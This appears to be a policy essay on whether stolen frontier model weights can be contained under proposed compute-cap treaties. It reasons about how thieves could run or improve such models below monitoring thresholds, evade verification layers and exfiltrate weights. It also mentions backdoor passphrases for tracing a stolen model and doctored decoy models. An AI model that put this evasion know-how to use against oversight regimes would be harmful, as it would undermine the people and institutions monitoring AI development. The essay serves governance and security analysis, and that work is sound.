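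As a remedy, the essay proposes red lines that a state would cross much earlier, for example by making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. The aim would be to prevent advanced AI altogether. A thief with fewer chips could run fewer copies of a stolen model, which would help the monitors, but no better model would come along to make the stolen one out of date.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, expects states to threaten sabotage against projects they see as imminent threats to their survival. A data centre full of automated researchers might qualify, but a stolen model running on two servers probably wouldn't, even if it were better than anything the agreement allowed others to build.

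### Why a model that never ages may still be tolerable

Defenders of a cap can reasonably reply that copying a model trained within the cap brings nobody closer to superintelligence, which the treaty exists to prevent, than training that model already did. A member state could also ask permission to train a similar model itself, so stealing one saves it some money and perhaps a few months. On the assumptions used earlier for an H100, 1,000 chips would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

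The victim also still has the model after the theft, and probably has more chips to run it on. If the agreement is meant to stop any one power from gaining a decisive lead over the others, a theft that brings the thief level with the victim does limited harm.

A stolen model that stays level with its competitors can still become less dangerous, because other people have time to prepare for what it can do. Software companies could use the victim's copy to find and repair the flaws that the thief's copy would exploit. Scher and colleagues accept that it may eventually be possible to harden all critical infrastructure against cyberattack, though they expect a dangerous period first. They are less hopeful about biological weapons, where attack may stay cheaper than defence. However, they also note that someone could discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better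 without changing its weights, and the thief could use that discovery too.

### When the thief is someone the rules were meant to exclude

These replies are much weaker when the stolen model is stronger than the cap allows and the thief is someone the rules were meant to keep from getting it.

If governments adopted the MIRI draft at the end of 2026, models as capable as Mythos Preview that were trained before the agreement would still exist, and their owners could keep running them. A state outside the coalition might then steal one. The treaty includes a presumption against selling such a state AI chips, let alone allowing it a training run of 10^26 FLOP, yet the state would indefinitely hold a model that no member could lawfully build again. The victim would still have its own copy, which helps somewhat if the danger is a shift in the balance of power. It helps little if the danger is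 that a small group uses the model to make a pathogen, because that danger depends on who has access to the model, whether or not the victim also has it.

Licences create the same problem while the agreement is in force. The draft's exceptions could allow a few developers to exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and another regime might reserve frontier training for a single international project. Each factor of ten between the licensed model and the general cap adds about 25 months to a thief's advantage, even if algorithms improve at the old rate. Supervision can also create more places to steal from, because the draft lets the technical body request copies of a monitored model during and after training. Scher and Thiergart even mention that, in place of secure testing arrangements, a state could steal a rival's model to evaluate it.

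Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would stop working once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or could do much of the work of AI development. Governments would then have to control inference as well as training. This is one reason the researchers want to halt early. As of August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. Later models are far stronger, so an agreement signed now would start from a riskier position than the one they had in mind.

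### What monitors can still do after a leak

Weight security becomes decisive when the aim is to control inference. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that their preferred approach, confining the weights to a few closely watched data centres, would take one to five years to arrange. They warn that strong security for weights "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

They also consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can read them, and keeping one small but essential part of the model in a central facility. Both work only if nobody else has a complete, readable copy. Once a thief has one, none of these methods can bring that model back under control, although they can still protect the next model.

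The monitors would then have to look for the chips running the stolen model. Governments could require nearly all AI chips to block unapproved models. Scher and Thiergart thought this might take two to six years and would give only weak guarantees. They thought it might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than about 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer hardware.

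The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a thief could run it without crossing the threshold. Scher and colleagues say the coalition might lower the threshold to eight chips. Eight chips have 640 gigabytes, which would still be enough if the thief compressed the weights to half a byte each and accepted some loss of quality. A model with ten trillion weights would need 63 chips even after compression. Running that many without monitoring would break the rule, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

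Some of the draft's other safeguards don't address the problem. Slow network links between chips, for instance, can prevent training but still allow inference, which is all the thief needs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) discusses measures for halting dangerous deployment as well as development, but a halt on deployment can be enforced only on chips that governments can find.

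Chip controls would still limit the scale at which a thief could use a stolen model. A hidden cluster of 16 chips can run one copy of a large model or a few copies of a smaller one, whereas a data centre can run thousands. That seriously handicaps a state that wants an automated research workforce, but it matters much less to a group that needs only one good adviser.

The coalition's one other option is to raise its cap and let its own members train a better model, which would make the leaked one out of date. The new model would be even more valuable to a thief.

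## Whether a better successor needs a training run that monitors would see

A thief who wants a better model than the stolen one can improve it or train a new one. Premise 3 of the obsolescence argument is that only a large training run can produce a better model, and premise 4 is that monitors would see the run in time to act. Both are fairly safe assumptions if the thief trains a new model from scratch with more computing power than the last one used. But developers get much of their progress in other ways, and a thief who has the weights can try most of them.

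### Getting more from the same weights

A model can do better without any change to its weights if the software around it lets it search the web or run code, or if it attempts a problem many times and the software picks the best attempt. Other improvements need a little fine-tuning. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C operations does a task as well with the technique as a model trained with an estimated C′ operations would do without it, the gain is C′/C.

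Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. Toolformer, for instance, was a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was at least 20. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as its original training, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1%. The computing needed to run the models varied more. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions to each maths problem gave a gain above 26 but multiplied the computing needed for each answer by 200.

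Suppose a stolen model took 10^26 FLOP to train. A technique with a gain of 5 would make it perform the task in question as well as a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the thief would need less than 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning.

These past results probably overstate how much a thief could still gain today. The gains were often narrow, and Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most importantly, they compared enhanced models with models that had no enhancements. Developers now train step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so a thief gets those gains with the weights and cannot add them again.

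New techniques keep appearing, though, and they often work on old weights. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), the extra training that lets a model benefit from longer reasoning can improve performance a lot with very little data or computing. Someone who had stolen a model before that discovery could have applied it afterwards. Because a thief can still use published techniques, even without the owner's updates, Premise 1, that a theft yields one fixed model, is too strong.

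A thief can also use more computation on each answer (inference), for example by letting the model reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), finds that 100 times as much inference typically raises a reasoning model's score from about 20% to 80% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. He also cites estimates that 1,000 times as much inference improves results about as much as 100 times as much training. At that rate, 10 times as much training is equivalent to about 32 times as much inference (1,000^½). On problems where longer reasoning helps, a thief with one copy of the model could get answers like those of a model with 10 times the training, but each would take about 32 times as long.

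Spending more inference compute on each task would poorly suit a state that wants thousands of automated workers, but it would suit a group with a single hard problem quite well. It does not put the thief ahead of other developers, who can do the same with their own models. It would not trigger any reporting duty either, since every existing threshold depends on training rather than inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

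### How much post-training can add

Reinforcement learning (RL), which is applied after pre-training, at first took little computing by comparison. Ord estimates that it used about 1% as much as pre-training for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and suggests something like 10% for o3, the next one. These figures are rough because companies keep the numbers secret. If pre-training took 10^25 FLOP, the RL took about 10^23 for o1 and 10^24 for o3.

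According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5 used less computing than the one for GPT-4.5, an earlier model. So a thief who took GPT-4o in 2024, and who knew everything OpenAI was about to learn, could have reached GPT-5 without any pre-training. At least the early training runs would have been hundreds of times smaller than the 10^26 FLOP threshold at which American reporting duties began. This counts heavily against premise 3.

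But by July 2025, RL could use about as much compute as pre-training, judging by a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4. From that point, ten times as much RL multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. Ord also calculates from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's AIME score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute. He concluded that RL gains requiring little extra compute were nearly over.

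Epoch AI replied that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Frontier models have also kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, so his forecast looks too pessimistic. But his accounting still matters to a thief, because the owner of a model stolen in late 2026 has probably already spent heavily on RL. The thief therefore cannot repeat the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 for 1% of the original cost.

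### What Cursor did with someone else's weights

A thief is in a similar position to a company that builds on another developer's open-weight model. Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by continuing the pre-training on a large collection of code and then applying RL on realistic programming tasks. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor engineers' own working sessions. That placed Composer 2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9). On the public Terminal-Bench, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7.

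Cursor had trained the model for the kind of work that CursorBench measures, so outside tests are more persuasive. Two months later the company released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi weights. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the new model came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents with 63 points, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65.

In its report on Composer 2, Cursor found that the model's average score and its best result over many attempts both rose throughout RL training. Several researchers have argued that RL mostly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. If so, only the average should rise, and the model's original weights would limit how far post-training could improve it. Cursor's results show that, at least in programming, post-training can improve a model more than that argument implies.

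Cursor appears to have used more computing to train its Composer models than went into the Kimi base they were built on. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% of the total computing. If these figures are right, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original model for Composer 2, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5. If Kimi K2.5 took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is plausible for its size, Cursor's training took roughly 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and 2.8 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. Runs of that size would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 but not California's of 10^26.

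The comparison with a thief is imperfect in two ways. First, Kimi K2.5 started well behind the frontier, and Cursor brought it close to the best models in one field without clearly passing them. A stolen frontier model would start at the top, where there is less to copy and its owner has already made the easier improvements. Second, Cursor stopped building on Kimi when it wanted a bigger advance. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces a much larger model that Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computing. Monitors would have little trouble finding the training site, which Cursor says has the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

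### The stolen model as a teacher

Companies can distil a rival's model by training their own models on outputs from its public service, but the rival can close their accounts. A thief who holds the weights doesn't need an account and can generate as many outputs as its chips allow.

The training can take very little compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to reason like its own DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this came to 4 billion tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the version with 32 billion weights needed about 8 × 10^20 operations (FLOP). The MIRI draft treaty requires approval only for training above 10^22 FLOP.

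| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active weights are those the model uses for any one token. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The 32-billion version kept most of its teacher's ability. The smallest version still did well on MATH, the easiest of the three tests, but lost nearly two-thirds of the AIME score. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

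For small models, distillation may be the best method available. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which studied models of up to 14 billion weights, notes that reinforcement learning at that scale usually gives worse results than distillation and costs much more.

But every student in the table scored below its teacher. Distillation can give a thief a version of the stolen model that runs on fewer chips, which makes it harder to find, but the thief wants a model that is better than the stolen one. To get one, the thief would train a larger or newer model partly on the stolen model's outputs. Epoch AI examined a similar problem, whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. It judged that distillation can reduce the computing needed several-fold across a broad set of skills, and by much more on narrow ones. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of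 its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the method. Epoch's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing several-fold but does not close it. Developers still need large-scale RL, because a model learns to reason in varied settings largely from its own trial and error.

If a successor to the stolen model would normally take 10^27 FLOP, a threefold saving reduces that to about 3 × 10^26, which still exceeds every threshold in the reporting laws. Only a saving of more than tenfold would bring the run below 10^26. Epoch's estimate is also for catching up with the teacher, so a thief who wants to surpass it should expect to save less.

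### Which runs a monitoring regime looks for

These runs vary widely in size. At the rate used earlier, about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29 days on 1,000 chips, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes as long on 100,000. The table compares runs of different sizes with the 10^26 FLOP run that produced a stolen model.

| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Share of the stolen model's training | Rule that applies above this size |
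|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 0.01% | MIRI draft: developers need approval |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 0.1% | MIRI draft: no further training of older models |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1% | MIRI draft: no training at all, with few exceptions |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 10% | EU AI Act: safety evaluations |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 100% | California's SB 53: transparency and incident reports |

Fine-tuning with less than 1% of the original training compute therefore takes at most 1,000 chips for a month. Reporting laws do not cover runs of that size. The MIRI draft does, which is one reason it has to be so intrusive. Training a new generation with ten times the stolen model's compute would take 100,000 chips nine and a half months, which is far above the last row of the table.

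RL takes more chip time than its FLOP count suggests. Much of the work is generating attempts, which chips do less efficiently than ordinary training. When Epoch AI converts FLOP into costs, it assumes chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in RL. On those assumptions, an RL run of 10^24 FLOP occupies 1,000 chips for two to eight months. This helps monitors who track how many chips are in use and for how long, but not those who rely on a FLOP threshold.

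*The Closing Window* (2026) states that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and the models developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Theft undermines the second condition even if nobody invents a better algorithm. Regulators choose a threshold by asking what a developer could build from scratch with that much computing. A thief who continues training a stolen 10^26 FLOP model for another 10^24 FLOP ends up with a far more capable model than anyone could build from scratch with 10^24. A rule could also count the computing used to train the starting weights, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to find out where the weights came from.

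### What six layers of verification could detect

Suppose the thief is a state that has signed an agreement with real inspections. Under the scheme of Baker and colleagues, whose six layers of verification appeared earlier, inspectors must check both that the state's declared computing is what the state says it is and that the state has no undeclared large-scale computing. A violator will choose whichever check is easier to get past, so the regime is only as strong as the weaker one. Within each check, one layer may catch a run that another misses. If three independent layers each had an even chance of catching a run, only one run in eight would escape all three.

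Under this scheme, a state declares the weights, data and code for its large training runs, and inspectors can rerun parts of the training to check the declaration. If a run starts from stolen weights, the state cannot explain where those weights came from, so inspectors who examined the run closely could detect the violation even if the run was modest in size.

But the proposal covers thousands of chips over several months. Three thousand H100s perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, so the proposal's scope begins near the EU's threshold and excludes light post-training. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips, and perhaps taps on the network between chips, might also verify rules on small-scale use of frontier models. They doubt that power sensors or staff-based methods would be reliable there, because the sensors' margins of error are larger than a small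 workload and small-scale use involves few people who could reveal it.

The layers that could detect modest runs are also the furthest from ready. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Monitors would therefore depend mostly on people for the next few years, which works best against large projects. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, any of whom might talk. A team that improves an existing model could be much smaller, and it will shrink further as AI does more of the engineering.

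Violations also become easier every year, because chips get faster and more plentiful and algorithms need less computing. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot block a given capability indefinitely. Governments could instead use it to monitor the newest models, so that they understand what those models can do and prepare defences before the capabilities spread. This is a more modest goal than the one assumed in premise 4.

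### Whether monitors would know what they had seen

Under MAIM, rivals have no treaty and must rely mainly on espionage and satellite images. Jason Ross Arnold describes four problems with this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

One problem with monitoring is that states can see chips, data centres and total computing, but satellites can't photograph new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data, which may matter as much. Progress may also come in spurts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. The work is harder to monitor because it is spread over many companies and sites; Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models. Finally, the spying that MAIM requires is dangerous because there is "a fine line" between watching a rival's project and stealing from it. This matters particularly for stolen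 weights, since an agency that has broken into a rival's company to check its progress may well be able to copy the model too.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company's release of this reasoning model in January 2025 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations and many American developers. Epoch AI guesses that o1, which OpenAI had announced four months earlier, took ten times R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s could have finished a run of R1's size in less than four months, and the run would have fallen below both the EU and American thresholds. DeepSeek was a known company and nobody had hidden R1, but the officials had misjudged what the company could achieve with its chips. A thief could surprise its rivals in the same way, and would have a frontier model to start from.

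The DeepSeek example shows that monitors can badly misjudge a run of a few times 10^24 FLOP, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would miss one a hundred times larger. DeepSeek was also catching up with o1 rather than overtaking it, and analysts have since become used to efficient Chinese models.

Monitors can also raise false alarms. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is about to pull ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. If they then sabotage the chips, they may start the conflict that deterrence was meant to prevent. Officials who fear this mistake have a reason to wait for better evidence, but waiting uses up the time that premise 4 depends on.

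In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A state can see and identify incoming missiles, but AI development might take place in hidden facilities, and even when it is visible, a rival may find it too hard to judge how capable or threatening the AI is. AI also advances gradually, so no single step clearly calls for a response. A thief who keeps improving a stolen model would be an extreme case, since each step could be small and look like ordinary work.

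Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to move underground easily. They expect a state that hands its AI research over to AI systems to need months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to intervene. They add that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This last point doesn't support premise 4, which needs visibility to be good, though it may be a fair defence of MAIM against other policies. Their hardware argument applies to training new frontier models, not to refining an old one on 1,000 chips.

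### Whether there would be time to act

Monitoring can stop a successor only if the training run lasts longer than the monitors need to detect it, work out what it is, and respond. Epoch AI uses three months as a typical length for a new run. If each of these three steps takes a month, the monitors finish just as the run does.

None of the three steps has a well-established duration, but there are reasons to expect the middle one to be slow. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, then open an investigation, then demand more intrusive checks, and only then call for a temporary pause or impose partial penalties. A government that faces a hostile rival and fears a false alarm would probably follow a similar process. If that process took four months, a three-month run would be over before anyone had tried to stop it.

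Monitors get more warning of a large run than its length suggests, though. Finishing 10^27 FLOP in three months takes about 320,000 H100s. A thief who doesn't have them must buy them and build somewhere to put them, so monitors can start looking well before the training begins. A thief who has the weights but not the methods behind them would probably also need to run many experiments. Epoch AI notes that even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that learn a great deal from the leaders, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

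This early warning is weaker if the thief is a state or company that already has a few hundred thousand chips serving customers. It can switch them to training without any change visible in satellite images. Power readings might reveal the switch, since training draws power in a recognisable pattern, but only if someone is taking readings at that site.

A small run gives almost no warning. If 1,000 chips that the thief already owns can finish the work in 29 days, monitors would have to identify the run within about two weeks to have two weeks left to respond. Shavit's inspection scheme is meant to detect forbidden runs from the past few months, so it would detect this one after it had ended. Late detection can still deter a state that fears sanctions or the loss of its chip supply, but it cannot undo the run, because the thief can by then copy the improved model just as it could copy the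 stolen one.

Monitoring is therefore much more likely to catch a thief training a new generation of model by scaling up than one improving the stolen model. Heavy post-training on the scale of Cursor's falls in between. It might occupy 10,000 chips for six weeks to three months, which is enough for a good inspection regime to detect but not enough for California's law to apply. Premises 3 and 4 hold if the thief needs a clear advance beyond the frontier, but not if a somewhat better copy is enough.

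Improvements that monitors miss also lengthen the advantage period. Suppose post-training adds 4 points to the stolen model's score on Epoch's capabilities index, and the models that the thief could otherwise use gain 14 points a year. Those models would then take about three and a half months longer to catch up. The same techniques may also improve those models, in which case the thief gains less.

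Even the protection against new generations weakens if algorithms keep improving. At the rate used earlier, the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A successor that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 in about two years and 10^25 in about four. Regulators can lower their thresholds to keep up, but each reduction means inspecting more ordinary users of AI chips.

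## Whether a theft happens only once

A thief who can also steal the victim's next model doesn't need to train a successor. Even if every theft yields only one fixed model (Premise 1), the thief can then stay up to date without a training run that monitors could detect.

### How repeated theft limits the gap

Suppose a thief steals the victim's best model every T months and needs D months to bring each one into use. The gap between them is the time since the thief's model was the victim's best. This gap is at most D months when a stolen model comes into use, and it grows until the next one is ready T months later. It therefore never exceeds T + D months, however long the thefts continue, and it averages about D + T/2.

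A stolen model beats the thief's best alternative for L + H − D months, the advantage period from earlier. A thief who steals a new model at least once per advantage period is always better off than without stealing. A thief who steals less often, every T months, is better off for a fraction (L + H − D) / T of the time. The table assumes newly released models (H = 0) and one month of setup.

| Interval between thefts | Largest gap behind the victim | Average gap | Time ahead of alternatives that lag by 7 months | Time ahead of alternatives that lag by 4 months |
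|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 4 months | Always | Half |
| 12 months | 13 months | 7 months | Half | A quarter |
| One theft only | No limit | Keeps growing | 6 months in total | 3 months in total |

A state whose own models trail by seven months could therefore stay ahead of its own industry indefinitely by stealing two models a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together release three or four models in six months, so the state could ignore most of them. If it stole only one a year, it would go back to domestic models for half the time, so its real gap would stop growing at seven months instead of reaching 13.

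Stealing models before release helps the thief further. If it gets each model three months early, yearly thefts keep it ahead of its own industry for nine months of every 12. With thefts every six months, its model would start each cycle two months ahead of the best public model and end four months behind.

Premises 3 and 4 are irrelevant as long as the thefts continue. The stolen models go out of date, but the thief replaces them, so the argument applies only from the last theft onwards. However, each theft returns the gap to D at best, so a thief who only steals can stay close to the victim but can't overtake it.

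### Whether the thief gets a second chance

How long a thief can keep stealing depends mostly on whether the victim notices. If the victim discovers each theft with probability p, and discovery shuts the thief out for good, the thief manages 1/p thefts on average, which is two if p is 50% and five if p is 20%. For the state that steals every six months and otherwise trails by seven months, the advantage would last 12 months in the first case and 30 in the second. Nobody has published an estimate of p for AI companies.

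The chance of noticing a theft could be low, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that intruders have got so far into American infrastructure that working out the extent will reportedly take years. He also notes that a hacked company may face no consequences if the public never learns of the theft, which gives it less reason to spend on security.

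During the Cold War, Soviet theft of Western technology went on for a long time and then stopped abruptly. In 1970 the Soviet Union set up a new branch of the KGB, its intelligence service, to collect this technology. A few American officials suspected this but had no proof until 1981, when France passed on 4,000 documents from a KGB officer who had volunteered to spy. Weiss, who worked on the response as a member of the White House staff, describes these events in *The Farewell Dossier*. By 1981 the branch had obtained two-thirds to three-quarters of what Soviet ministries had asked for. Western governments then expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and the branch's operations in Europe collapsed.

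For 11 years the victims did not notice the thefts or tighten their security, which fits Banerjee's doubt that a thief gets only one chance. His suggestion that a thief may get only one fits the end of the story, when a defector gave the thefts away.

Weiss also proposed supplying the Soviets with goods that would pass inspection and fail later. By his account, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. He reasoned that the plan would succeed even if the KGB found out, because the KGB would then distrust everything it had stolen. An AI company that spotted an intruder could similarly leave a doctored model for the intruder to steal. Standard tests by the thief might miss a fault that appears only in rare situations.

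A developer may also be able to recognise its model after a theft. Banerjee suggests training the model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, which the developer could then try on any suspicious service. This would catch a thief who sells access to the model or publishes it, but not a state that keeps the model for its own staff. Such a state would also have good reason to hide the theft, since discovery could prevent it from stealing the next model.

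As Brundage says, attackers need to succeed only once, but a thief who wants every new model has to succeed every time. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance of four successes in a row is one in 16. But a thief who fails can try again, and one who tries every six months and succeeds half the time still gets a new model once a year on average.

An intelligence service with a well-placed insider is therefore the most likely to get a second chance to steal weights, and a criminal group that wants to sell what it took is the least likely.

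### Distillation as a continuing flow

A company can also draw on a rival's models for years without breaking in. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

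The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports US intelligence agencies' accusations. DeepSeek allegedly ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024. Moonshot allegedly took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models from mid-2025, and Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies consider distillation central to how these companies build models. They also say that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what it spent to get this data.

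A few billion tokens is about what DeepSeek needed to teach Alibaba's Qwen models to reason like R1, so the alleged amounts are large enough to matter, even though pre-training uses trillions.

The Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing directed them. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but object to its use to extract capabilities that the American companies restrict.

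If the allegations are right, public complaints did little to stop the distillation. The companies reportedly used fraudulent accounts and a grey market of intermediaries, and when a provider blocked one route, their systems automatically switched to another. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained publicly earlier in the year, and the White House did so in April, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Any distillation of GPT-5.5 therefore came after the American side had objected.

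Distillation is weaker than theft in a way that matters to monitors, because the company still has to train its own model. Distillation mainly shortens L, so the lags measured earlier probably already include some of its effect. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that abilities acquired this way may not last as American companies get better at detecting it. He may be right, but better detection of distillation would make weights a more attractive target. If L grew from seven months to ten, each theft of a newly released model would give the thief nine months of advantage instead of six.

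The agencies suggest that providers could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, a defence that resembles Weiss's. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

Ideas are the other continuing flow. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how a company could protect the techniques and know-how that make its AI better or cheaper. A company can keep its weights file on a few secure servers, but these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, and a visitor can pick one up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

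Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain such insights. The experts they consulted thought it highly feasible for attackers at every skill level to use spies and careless or disloyal employees. The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people or machines hold a complete insight. The report sets out five levels of protection. The lower two are close to ordinary good practice, and a company could probably reach the third without fundamentally changing how it operates. The top two, meant to protect against the most capable states, could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication that would affect the daily work of researchers who rely on talking to each other.

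Stolen ideas matter to premises 3 and 4 because they reduce the computing needed to train a successor. At the usual rate of progress, a thief whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as much computing as the victim for the same result. If the victim's next model takes 10^27 FLOP, the thief needs 3 × 10^27, or nearly a million H100s for three months. A thief who also has the victim's latest methods needs about 320,000 H100s for the same period. Monitors could still find this smaller project.

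Brundage agrees that ideas are hard to keep secret, and concludes that companies should concentrate on protecting the weights. A person can remember an algorithmic secret and pass it on in a sentence or two. The weights of a large model take up terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, since even a company's own researchers can usually send the model requests and read the answers. Ideas are also of little use without chips to run them on, and governments can control chips to some extent. He therefore wants data centres that let approved kinds of traffic through and make it very hard to copy the weights out.

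Because model files are large, defenders can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If an intruder could send out only 100 kilobytes a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 116 days. That would raise D from one month to nearly five. A state whose own models trail by seven months would then gain about two months from the theft, and a thief who could otherwise use open-weight models four months behind would gain nothing. The intruder would also have to start again for each new model.

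But a busy service can't run on a connection that slow. Sending a million people 200 bytes of text a second each takes 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate the same file could leave in 83 minutes. So besides limiting total traffic, the data centre must be able to tell genuine answers from disguised pieces of the file. This is presumably why Brundage wants each cable to have equipment at both ends that lets through only certain kinds of data.

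He admits that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while chips work on it, did not scale to full-size models when he wrote, and he wanted governments to pay for research and testing. He also addresses the objection that a rival can simply distil the model. He argues that distillation often gives an inferior copy, so some attackers will still want the original. The Chinese models released after his essay are much closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's were then, which weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, since Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models badly in the Chrome hacking tests.

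### Whether copying leaves the copier behind

People who doubt that theft can keep a country near the frontier often cite the Soviet chip industry, which the historian Chris Miller describes in his book *Chip War*. According to a review of the book by Flamm (2024), Soviet officials adopted a "copy it" policy towards Western chips early in the Cold War and backed it with espionage. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, Miller says the Soviets "succeeded in copying, but copying left them behind the curve". He thinks the policy was bound to fail because chips kept improving and Western makers sold to a far larger market.

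Flamm adds that Western chipmaking came to depend on a growing number of specialised machines and materials from separate suppliers, so a copier had to obtain more and more things besides the chip. The policy also displaced Soviet research. Leese (2023) writes in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* that the Soviets dropped most of their independent computer development in the 1970s, when it looked as if they could buy what they needed from the West. Weiss puts them more than a decade behind in computers and microelectronics.

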